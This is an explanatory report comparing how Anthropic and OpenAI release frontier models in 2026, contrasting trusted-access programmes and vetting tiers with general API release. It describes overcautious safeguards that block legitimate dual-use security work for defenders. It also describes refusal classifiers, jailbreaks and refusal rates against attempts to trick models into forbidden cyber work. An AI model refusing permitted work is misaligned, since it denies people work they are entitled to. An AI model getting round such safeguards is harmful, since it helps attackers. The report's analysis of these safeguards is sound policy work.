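# Restricted and general release of frontier AI models: trusted-access programmes compared with open APIs under developers' own usage policies

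## How AI developers release their models

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day, and the company that builds it decides who may use it and on what terms. Most releases take one of two forms. In a general release, anyone who opens an account and accepts the terms can use the model, through an app or from their own software. In a trusted-access programme, the developer vets people or organisations and gives those it accepts either a model that other customers cannot use or looser safeguards on the same model. Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, use both forms at the same time.

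Choosing between restricted and general release is hard because much of what a strong model can do is dual use, meaning that it helps both defenders and attackers. For example, a model that finds software flaws can help an engineer fix them or a criminal exploit them. If a developer sells the model to everyone, it has to catch criminals by filtering and monitoring use. Selling only to selected customers means that the developer mainly has to choose them well, but it also excludes many honest engineers. A comparison of the two approaches should cover what each restricts, whom it admits, how much serious harmful use it leaves possible (its misuse exposure), how much of that use the developer can see, and what has happened under it so far.

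### Weights, safeguards and exploits

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called model weights. *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023) defines these as the values that specify how an input becomes an output. Setting them through training is very expensive, but copying the finished file costs almost nothing. Anyone with a copy can run the model without needing anyone's permission, and can train it further to change how it behaves.

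Not everyone has the hardware to run every published model. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that Llama 3.1 405B, a large model whose weights Meta had published, needed at least eight high-end graphics processors, which cost about $200,000 for the chips alone. A much smaller model from the Chinese company DeepSeek ran on a personal computer. Renting hardware by the hour makes large models much more accessible.

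Most commercial models run on servers operated by the developer or a cloud company, and customers reach them through an API (application programming interface), a fixed way for one program to send requests to another. The customer's software sends text and gets text back, while the model's weights stay on the servers.

Customers also accept a usage policy, the developer's own rules on what they may do with the model. An early policy for OpenAI's API (OpenAI, 2021) banned spam, harassment, political campaigning and, under the heading of malware, attempts to generate ransomware or viruses. Because rules alone don't prevent misuse, developers add safeguards. The oldest is the trained refusal, in which the developer trains the model to decline certain requests. Users have found many ways to phrase requests so that the model answers anyway, and these are called jailbreaks. Another safeguard is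 the blocking classifier, a separate automated system that scans requests or outputs and stops those it classifies as dangerous.

A model's tendency to refuse certain requests is stored in its weights, so downloaded copies have it too, though anyone who has the weights can try to train it away. A classifier is a separate program that works only while the developer is running the model, because someone with a downloaded copy can leave it out.

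In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner does not allow. An exploit is the code or input that takes advantage of the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about or has not yet had time to fix, so no patch exists when an attacker uses it. Known flaws remain dangerous even after a patch is released, because many owners install patches late. Defenders also routinely write exploits, to prove that a flaw is real and to decide which flaws to fix first.

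### One request, from account to answer

Suppose a programmer wants a model to look for vulnerabilities in a mail server and to write an exploit for whatever turns up. On a typical commercial API the request passes through these stages:

1. The programmer opens an account, accepts the usage policy and gives payment details. The developer can turn the applicant away here, and it now has a record of who claims to be asking.
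2. The developer issues a key, a secret string that accompanies every request and ties it to the account. It can limit how many requests the key may send in an hour, and it can cancel the key.
3. The request arrives, and a classifier may read it before any answer goes out. The developer can block the request or pass it to a weaker model, which is what Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes for flagged requests to Fable.
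4. The model produces an answer, or declines because of its training.
5. A classifier may read the output as well, and the developer can cut it off.
6. The developer stores the exchange, for a period that depends on the contract, and can search it afterwards for patterns that no single request would show. If it finds abuse, it can ban the account.

Some business customers negotiate zero data retention, which means the provider does not store their prompts and outputs after processing them. Most of stage six does not apply to these customers.

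None of the stages reveals the programmer's intent. The request for a mail-server exploit reads the same whether it comes from the server's owner or a thief, and a filter can use only the text and the account. The account may not belong to the person typing, because many customers are companies that build products on the API. For this reason, OpenAI (2020) asked early applicants who would use their applications. People also share passwords and screens, and Solaiman (2023) pointed out in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that the releasing organisation cannot fully monitor this.

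With a downloaded model, stages one to three and five to six are gone. Only the trained refusal in stage four is left.

### From internal use to open weights

Developers have several options between keeping a model in-house and giving it away. The table orders them by how many people have access.

| Form of release | Who can use the model | What limits harmful use | Can the developer withdraw it? |
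|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's own staff | Company rules and security | Yes, unless the weights leak |
| Named partners | Organisations the developer picks | Choice of partners, contract, monitoring | Yes |
| Open application with vetting | Applicants who pass a check | The check, monitoring, any safeguards left on | Yes |
| General release with safeguards | Anyone with an account | Refusals, classifiers, account checks, bans | Yes |
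| General release with few safeguards | Anyone with an account | Mostly the usage policy and the threat of a ban | Yes |
| Open weights | Anyone with the hardware | Refusals, which users can remove | No |

The table is ordered by how strictly developers limit who can use a model, not by danger. People admitted under the stricter forms often get more from the model than the public does. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single model that everyone can use with strong safeguards and that vetted organisations can apply to use with fewer. A weak model with open weights may well do less harm than a strong one shared with forty partners, if one of them is careless. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) splits access into three separate questions: which parts of the model the developer shares, what people may do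 with them, and which group gets them.

The forms of release differ most in the last column of the table. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can narrow access, add a filter or switch the model off. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after launching them, and later restored access to Fable. Nobody can withdraw published weights in this way. Kembery and colleagues note that one bad decision to publish weights could pose a threat indefinitely and anywhere in the world, because copies circulate without any record of who holds them.

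Developers have also tried letting only approved people download the weights, with poor results. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers case by case, and the weights were online about a week after it began taking requests, according to Brammer. Stability AI had planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but they leaked after 12 days, according to Solaiman. Vetting can be somewhat effective while the developer keeps the weights, but once approved users have their own copies, any one of them can leak them.

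Even when a developer can withdraw access to a model, it cannot take back the outputs customers already have. A banned customer still has any working exploit obtained before the ban, as well as any answers collected by the thousands to train a rival model, a practice known as distillation.

### Where the ideas came from

The debate over release began in earnest with GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters (individual weights) that would now seem harmless. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced the model and announced that the company would withhold it for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. OpenAI instead published a version less than a tenth the size. In May 2019 it named this approach "staged release", which meant publishing successively larger versions and looking for harm between releases. That month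 it released a version with 345 million parameters and gave selected partners in AI and security research the full model to study.

OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 in November 2019, nine months after the first. By then, its partners at Cornell University had surveyed readers, who gave the largest version's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down, so the increase in size seemed to add little. Partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for their own cause. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but conceded that it could not be aware of every threat. This weakens the finding considerably, because OpenAI could not see what people did with the smaller versions after it released their weights.

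Withholding the full GPT-2 had not prevented others from reproducing it. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI knew of five other groups that had done so, and that two Brown University graduate students with no background in language modelling also succeeded. OpenAI had said from the start that some researchers could reproduce the model, and that withholding it would allow time for discussion. The same reasoning applies in 2026, with higher stakes, because in practice one developer's restriction lasts only until someone else offers an equivalent model.

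When OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, it dropped staged publication, kept the weights private and offered access by request through an API in private beta. It said that selling access would pay for research, that the models were too big for most people to run anyway, and that an API would let it respond to misuse, whereas it could never adjust access to a published model. The first reason is commercial and the third is about safety, and it is hard to tell from outside how much each mattered. Besides vetting customers, OpenAI reviewed each application built on GPT-3 before it could go live, checking how risky and open-ended it was and what its makers would do about abuse.

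On 18 November 2021 OpenAI ended the 17-month waitlist for its API and let developers in supported countries sign up and start at once, crediting progress with its safeguards. Some of those safeguards were fairly light by present standards. The content filter, for instance, was a free tool that OpenAI offered to developers. Anthropic followed the same sequence with its strongest models in 2026, restricting access at first and moving to general release once it trusted its safeguards.

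OpenAI (2024) later gave an example in favour of API access in a comment to the US government on open weights. It said it had worked with Microsoft to find and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines without any contact with OpenAI. This seems right, but it does not show that the disruption stopped the hackers' operations rather than sending them to another tool.

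Toby Shevlane, a researcher on AI governance, set out the theory in *Structured access* (2022). Under structured access, developers arrange controlled, arm's-length interactions with a system instead of handing it out. The developer must restrict how people use the system and prevent them from undoing the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. In a shorter piece, *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane connected this to the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that by the time a technology's effects are plain, it is too late to reverse them. A developer that can still withdraw its model can at least partly avoid this problem. Shevlane also considered it a weakness of the GPT-3 arrangement that OpenAI alone decided what to permit, and suggested that a neutral third party or a government might take over some of those decisions.

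Solaiman then published a scale of openness in 2023 with six levels, from fully closed through staged release, hosted access, API access and downloadable weights to fully open, where the training data and code are also public. Brammer extended the scale to seven levels later that year and concluded, partly from expert judgement where data were lacking, that the risk of malicious use rises with access. Both scales reflect the dispute at the time over how much of a model developers should release. They give API access one or two levels, but it covers all four middle rows of the table above. Developers of the strongest models now mostly choose among those four.

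Developers can also restrict access to a model in order to help defenders. OpenAI suggested in its 2024 comment that operators of critical infrastructure might get early access to a model to strengthen their defences, much as security researchers keep a newly found flaw quiet until the maker has patched it. In 2025 policy researchers developed this idea into a full proposal called differential access. They argued that attackers will eventually get comparable abilities by stealing a model, building one or using an open one that lags slightly behind the best, so a developer that refuses everybody leaves defenders unprepared. They proposed that developers instead give defenders a head start, a period in which defenders have the capability and attackers cannot yet obtain it from any source.

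The proposal has three levels of access, which become more restrictive as a model's hacking ability grows. Under "promote access", the developer distributes the tool widely and encourages defenders to use it. Under "manage access", it checks identities and controls who gets which capability. Under "deny by default", it admits only a select few, whom it vets rigorously and monitors continuously. The developer would choose among defenders based on how securely each could handle the tool and how much the rest of society depends on that defender.

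Those two criteria can conflict. A hospital that suffers ransomware attacks is critical, but it may have hardly any security staff and would be a poor custodian of a powerful hacking model. The proposed solution is to favour defenders whose work protects others, such as software suppliers and security firms, so that the hospital benefits through the products it already uses. This works only if the suppliers fix what they find and the hospital installs the fixes before the head start ends.

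## What is restricted: the model, its safeguards or its outputs

Developers restrict access to AI capabilities in four main ways. With a withheld model, the public has no access at all. With split safeguards, everyone can use the model, but only approved customers can use it with some safeguards off. With a restricted variant, the developer trains a separate version for specialists and vets anyone who asks for it. With output-only access, customers cannot use the model itself and buy only what it produces, such as a list of flaws in their own code. Anthropic and OpenAI between them used all four from April to November 2026. Depending on the method, honest customers without approval may lose everything a model can do or only its help with hacking.

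### Withholding the whole model

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 as a general-purpose model that the company did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic instead gave access to members of Project Glasswing, a named-partner programme, in which the developer chooses the members and does not take open applications. The eleven launch partners were the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

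Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Once the credits ran out, members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the word fragments developers bill for).

Anthropic withheld the model because, in a few weeks of testing, the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It had found nearly all of them without human steering. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to the machine. Anthropic said it wanted everyone to have models of this class eventually, but first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to test these safeguards on a weaker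 model.

Withholding a model removes the need for a filter to separate defenders' requests from attackers', but it also shuts out people who have no interest in security. Mythos Preview, for example, had the highest scores of any model on several tests of ordinary programming, yet a company that wanted it for accounting software could not get it.

On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme from roughly 50 partners to about 150 more, in over 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the new members came partly from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, and a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. The total of about 200 members was still far below the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers that Anthropic thought would need such tools. Anthropic said it was working towards general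 release as fast as it could, but that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had robust enough safeguards.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

One week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public as Claude Fable 5 and to approved users as Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model.

Fable's blocking classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the system blocks some flagged requests but sends most to Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 is a weaker model that, according to Axios, cannot reason well enough to complete the high-risk requests. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable instead gave degraded answers to prompts about building cutting-edge AI.

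Anthropic lifted some of these safeguards for Mythos 5. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* names the first users as Glasswing partners, the US government and approved biology researchers.

Anthropic found its safeguards good enough a week after saying that nobody had such safeguards, probably in part because it had asked for safeguards that were both strong and precise, and then settled for strong ones. In August it described Fable 5 as "blocking dual-use cyber work", which means that defenders lost the same functions as attackers. Anthropic's figure for how often the fallback occurs is under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester, but most sessions have nothing to do with security, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a security engineer runs into the block.

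Anthropic has kept the two-name arrangement since, apart from a withdrawal that the US government ordered in June. It launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November at the same price, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so a customer cannot buy the looser version by paying more. Organisations apply for Mythos through either the Cyber Verification Program, for security teams, or the Life Sciences Verification Program, for biomedical researchers.

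Fable scores almost as well as Mythos on a test of scientific research by AI agents. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos, and attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. For cybersecurity and protein design, the two fields where Anthropic meant to create a gap, it published only the Mythos scores, for example 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test. The published results therefore do not show how large the gap is in those fields.

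Split safeguards also apply to models cheaper than Mythos. Since 6 October, the Cyber Verification Program has offered three tiers of access, with fewer blocks on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 as well as access to Mythos. Anthropic said that Glasswing's members would move into one of these tiers, Specialized Access. This made its named-partner programme part of a scheme to which any security team can apply.

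### Astra and the "Critical" threshold

OpenAI also used split safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing on 3 September 2026. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own policy for grading dangerous capabilities and deciding what protections they need. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out two conditions, either of which is enough for the rating:

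- The model can find zero-day vulnerabilities of all severity levels and build working exploits for them, in many hardened real-world critical systems, without human intervention. (A hardened system is one whose makers have taken special care to secure it.)
- The model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack from beginning to end against hardened targets, when someone gives it only a high-level goal.

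OpenAI first tested Astra on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into exploits, and Astra scored 100%. Some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, between June and August 2026. All were in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. On this version, Astra ran arbitrary code far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while generating much less text. It also found and used two vulnerabilities that nobody had reported.

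Human experts then directed tests against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra built a chain of exploits that ran commands on the computer as soon as someone opened a web page file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

These results bear mainly on the first condition. They show Astra breaking into software, which is only part of a complete attack on a defended organisation. Whether a browser, an operating system and V8 amount to "many" systems is also a matter of judgement, and OpenAI made that judgement itself. Although the rating helps to advertise Astra, OpenAI had some reason not to give it too readily, because it required stronger safeguards before release, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release to add them. The rating therefore seems reasonable.

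OpenAI obtained the published exploit results with safeguards loosened to the level approved defenders get. "Critical" therefore describes what Astra can do, which is considerably more than an ordinary customer can get from it. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

For a while, most vetted defenders had no more of Astra's hacking ability than the public did, because OpenAI admitted users to the model's advanced cyber functions in an unusual order. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, OpenAI started with a small group of "alpha testers", which it declined to name but which included the US government and companies already in its trusted-access programme. It then released the model generally with the strict safeguards on. Other approved defenders were to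 get looser safeguards later, through an access level called Daybreak Blue, once OpenAI was confident that it had calibrated the model properly.

### Training a separate model for specialists

A developer can switch a classifier off for one customer and leave it on for the rest. A model's trained refusals are harder to lift because they are part of its weights, so OpenAI has trained separate versions that refuse less.

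The earliest of these in 2026 was GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI announced on 14 April, a week after Project Glasswing. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes it as a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses legitimate security work less often and has some added skills, such as analysing a program without its source code. It was available to the highest tiers of Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme OpenAI had started in February and was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", a fairly pointed remark given that Anthropic had just picked its partners by hand. However, OpenAI also limited its most permissive model to selected vendors, organisations and researchers at first.

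OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares three levels of access using a published vulnerability in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. When a user asked for a demonstration exploit, ordinary GPT-5.5 declined and offered a version scanner or detection rules instead. GPT-5.5 with trusted access wrote the exploit, but declined when the user then asked to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a tool for doing so and tested it on a vulnerable test server. OpenAI said it trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

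In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two levels under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general model without the external filters. Daybreak Red gives them a specially trained model, at that time GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version carried out requests for advanced work such as chaining exploits or bypassing a login:

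| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, general release | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

On these requests, retraining the model made an enormous difference, while removing the filters made almost none. OpenAI designed the test to measure refusals, so it does not show how well the models did the work. The general model did better on some tests of skill. GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue did best on ExploitBench under the standard limits, and GPT-5.6 Sol also beat the Cyber model at finding and writing up vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributed to the Cyber model's shorter reports. The Cyber model did better on another exploit-writing test and at judging how serious a new flaw was. Overall, its users benefited more from fewer refusals than from greater ability.

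GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, is a version of Astra, and OpenAI rates both Critical. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) relays OpenAI's report that the model reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, against 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol with the same supporting software. Because GPT-5.6 Sol belongs to the previous generation, the comparison does not separate the effect of GPT-6 Cyber's special training from the general improvement in Astra. OpenAI also trained the model to stay within the scope researchers set. OpenAI first gave access to only some Daybreak Red customers and said it would extend access to the rest.

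In biology, OpenAI has restricted a model variant more because it is skilled than because it is permissive. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a model for drug discovery and related research with a deeper understanding of chemistry, protein engineering and genomics. OpenAI offered it to qualified enterprise customers in the United States from 16 April, and early users included Amgen and Moderna. On 11 September, OpenAI opened applications to eligible organisations worldwide. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* states that buying a subscription does not give access.

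At launch, GPT-Rosalind beat the general model, GPT-5.4, on 6 of the 11 tasks in LABBench2, a set of laboratory research tasks. On the other five, a biologist without approval could do as well or better with GPT-5.4. In another test, the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics supplied unpublished RNA sequences and asked for predictions of what they would do. The best of GPT-Rosalind's ten submissions ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts, though taking the best of ten improves any entrant's result.

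Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved researchers Mythos 5.2, the same model that the public uses as Fable, rather than a separately trained variant. Approved users therefore get each improvement as soon as the public does, whereas users of a variant have to wait for it to be trained. Daybreak Red customers were still using GPT-5.6-Cyber in September, when Astra was already on general sale, and did not get a version built on Astra until November.

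### Selling the findings without the model

On 21 August Anthropic began to offer some of Mythos 5's abilities to customers who could not use the model itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is greatest when a user can talk to a model directly and steer it towards harm, and much lower when the user can receive only a particular kind of output, such as a patch.

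The product is Claude Security, which scans a company's code for vulnerabilities. In June it still ran on public models such as Opus 4.8. With Mythos 5 it works as follows:

1. An administrator at a company with a Claude Enterprise plan switches the product on, and a user picks a body of code to scan.
2. Mythos 5 reads the code and returns a list of findings, each with a type of weakness, a severity, a level of confidence and a suggested fix.
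3. The user opens a separate coding tool to make the fix. That tool runs on whatever models the company can already use, so the scan does not open a back door to Mythos.
4. A person reviews and approves every patch.

The user cannot ask Mythos at any point to write an exploit for the vulnerabilities it finds. Anthropic has since moved the product to Mythos 5.2. It also said in August that it was working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their own tools on the same principle.

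*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a similar OpenAI scheme that relies more on people. Firms such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike use Daybreak models in their work for clients but do not give clients access to them. In a penetration test, for instance, the firm's staff direct the model to break into the client's systems, and the client receives the results. The client cannot misuse the model, but a careless or dishonest employee of the firm could. Claude Security requires trusting fewer people because a fixed interface keeps the user away from the model.

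Findings are dual use as well, because a list of unpatched flaws in a widely used program is valuable to an attacker even without exploits. Anthropic says that Claude Security is for scanning code the customer owns, but the August announcement does not explain how the company checks this, and a copy of a public open-source project looks the same whoever uploads it. An attacker who got the list would still have to write the exploits with another tool. Output-only access therefore probably removes help with writing exploits, the most dangerous step, but leaves some help with finding flaws.

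### Hard cases and changes over time

Astra is on general sale but behaves differently for approved accounts, so it can be hard to tell whether it is one model or two. Such releases can be classified by whether the developer serves different weights to the two groups. With Daybreak Blue, OpenAI serves the same model with different safeguards, so this is a case of split safeguards. GPT-6 Cyber has had further training, so it is a restricted variant.

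Astra slightly complicates this test because it shows that trained refusals can also vary between accounts without a second model. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. Astra therefore has at least three levels of strictness, for flagged, ordinary and approved users.

Product names don't help much in telling these apart. Anthropic sells one model under two names, while OpenAI uses the name Astra for several levels of access. Software developers with Daybreak Red approval can request a model called "gpt-daybreak-red-latest", a label that OpenAI can reassign to a newer model.

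A preview for partners that later becomes general raises a different problem. Mythos Preview itself never went on general sale, but nine weeks after its announcement the public could use its successor as Fable 5. Most of what Anthropic had withheld in April, such as the stronger programming, was then available to anyone. The hacking ability that had led Anthropic to withhold the model was not. The word "preview" is no guide here either, because GPT-Rosalind left its research preview in September and still requires approval. A classification holds only for a particular date, as the main releases of 2026 show:

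| Date (2026) | Release | What the developer restricted | Who could get the restricted part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | Whole model | Eleven launch partners and over 40 other organisations |
| 14 April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Trained variant | Highest tiers of Trusted Access for Cyber |
| 16 April | GPT-Rosalind | Trained variant | Qualified US enterprises; worldwide from 11 September |
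| 7 May | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Trained variant | Defenders of critical infrastructure |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview, expansion | Whole model | About 150 more organisations |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Safeguards | Glasswing partners, US government, approved biologists |
| 10 August | GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | Safeguards | Approved defenders |
| 10 August | GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | Trained variant | Defenders approved for advanced work |
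| 21 August | Claude Security on Mythos 5 | Everything except outputs | Claude Enterprise customers, who get outputs only |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Safeguards | Alpha testers, with Daybreak Blue to follow |
| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber | Trained variant | Selected Daybreak Red customers |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Safeguards | Organisations approved for cyber or biology work |

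Anthropic and OpenAI both sell their strongest general models to anyone for programming and office work, and both require approval for advanced help with exploits, so it makes little sense to call one company restrictive and the other open. A restricted product can also have a lower danger rating than one on general sale. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only approved defenders could use, was rated High, one level below Critical. From 3 September until GPT-6 Cyber appeared two months later, the OpenAI model with the highest danger rating was therefore the one on general sale, and the public relied on Astra's safeguards to block its most dangerous abilities.

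## How applicants to trusted-access programmes are vetted

When a developer loosens safeguards for approved customers, a lot depends on whom it approves. A criminal who gets in has the help with exploits that the safeguards exist to withhold, while an honest tester who fails the check has to work with a model that refuses much of the job. Anthropic and OpenAI each run a large programme for security work that takes open applications. Their help pages for applicants, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's page on Daybreak, describe five tiers between them. (A red team is a group that attacks an organisation's systems with permission, to find weaknesses before a real attacker does.)

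| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Evidence beyond identity | Approved users | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | A description of the work | No default limit; an individual's approval covers only that person | Two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, simulated attacks, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations | Proof of an established testing team or firm | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
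| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids; research on the most severe techniques | Organisations | Authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access blocks | Up to 25 | None set |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Incident response, malware analysis, code review, checking flaws and patches | Organisations, governments and individuals | Possibly details of security capabilities and planned work | No figure given | None given |
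| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced authorised security assessments and vulnerability research | Business and enterprise organisations | As for Blue | No figure given | None given |

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately blocks most security work on its general models to limit what malicious users can do. People who only review their own code, patch known flaws or sort through security alerts don't need the programme. Until 6 October 2026 the programme had one access tier, which covered Opus and Sonnet models but not direct use of Mythos. It now has three, all of which include Mythos.

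An application goes through these steps:

1. An owner or administrator submits one application for the whole organisation, or an individual applies alone. Applicants need a paid account, and the two upper tiers require an Enterprise or API account.
2. The applicant proves who they are. This takes a physical passport, driving licence or identity card, and sometimes a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number.
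3. The applicant describes the security work, attests to a set of security controls and, for the upper tiers, supplies further evidence.
4. Anthropic decides. An organisation that asks for Red Team Access and already qualifies for Defense Access gets the lower tier while it waits. Rejected applicants can try again after seven days.
5. On Enterprise and API accounts, an administrator then assigns the access to particular staff, because approval alone does not turn it on.

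The evidence required for Red Team Access depends on who is applying. An established testing firm needs only one of the following in its own name: a recent CVE credit, which names the firm as the finder of a flaw listed in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities; the right to issue CVE numbers; full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams; or a testing accreditation such as CREST.

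A smaller firm with none of these must show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its testing services, at least two testers with recognised certificates, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. A company's in-house red team must document the company's security programme and give the team's leader and rough size. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance, and supply certificates, published work or a redacted report. Government teams provide much the same evidence, except for the security programme documents.

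Anthropic reviews each application for Specialized Access together with the US government. Running a power grid does not by itself qualify a company, and Anthropic directs most operators of critical infrastructure to Defense Access.

Anthropic bans some activity in every tier: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system until it stops responding), physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request in which the user states a malicious intent. The ban on stated malicious intent will catch only careless criminals, since competent ones would not state it. The programme does not change Anthropic's safeguards in other fields, such as biology.

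The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives five reasons why an organisation might not get access. Its main business may not be defensive, or Anthropic may be unable to confirm who it is. It may operate somewhere with a high risk that others will divert the capabilities or that the law will compel it to hand over access. It may mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, which makes Anthropic more cautious. Or it may have applied for a tier whose requirements it doesn't meet. An honest and competent firm can therefore fail vetting because of where it is based or who its customers are. The page names no countries, so a firm abroad cannot easily tell in advance whether its location will count against it.

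### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI started its programme eight months before Anthropic's October expansion. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot on 5 February, alongside the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. Restrictions based only on the request had hindered legitimate work, so OpenAI decided to consider the user's identity too. Researchers who needed a more permissive model could express interest in an invite-only programme.

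By April, individuals could apply to OpenAI's cyber defence programme by verifying their identity on a web page, and companies could apply through their OpenAI representative, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. The verification company Persona processed the photos of individuals' identity documents, as the software developer Simon Willison noted at the time.

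In August OpenAI replaced the earlier levels with Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. An individual applying for Blue must now be at least 18, live in a supported region and have an eligible paid plan. Before the identity check, the applicant must also register at least one physical security key and turn on Advanced Account Security, which requires two secure ways of signing in. In August OpenAI set 1 September as the start date for the key requirement, but its troubleshooting page lists 1 October as the deadline for existing users.

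An administrator applies on an organisation's behalf. OpenAI may ask about the organisation's security capabilities and planned work. It then considers identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion fits the idea behind differential access, that defenders who protect many others should get access first, but it is so vague that a small firm can't tell what would satisfy it. Buying a large contract does not guarantee approval.

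Approval takes effect only after an administrator enables Daybreak for particular staff or a particular API project and the user turns it on for the request. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, it is off by default, so an approved company's work runs under ordinary safeguards unless the user turns Daybreak on. This seems a sensible precaution, though approved users may get unexpected refusals if either step is missed.

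Access also depends on the model. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two of OpenAI's other general models. On the original GPT-6 Astra, Blue users get reduced refusals only inside an organisation that also has Red approval, and on GPT-6.2 Astra, the request itself must use Red. Most Blue users therefore still don't have the less restrictive Astra that OpenAI promised them in September. Organisations with Red approval can also use GPT-5.6-Cyber, but GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval and accepts API requests only from network addresses on an agreed list.

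OpenAI has narrowed eligibility for Red since its launch. In August it said approved individuals could have either tier. Individuals can no longer apply for Red, although a few may hold it as an exception.

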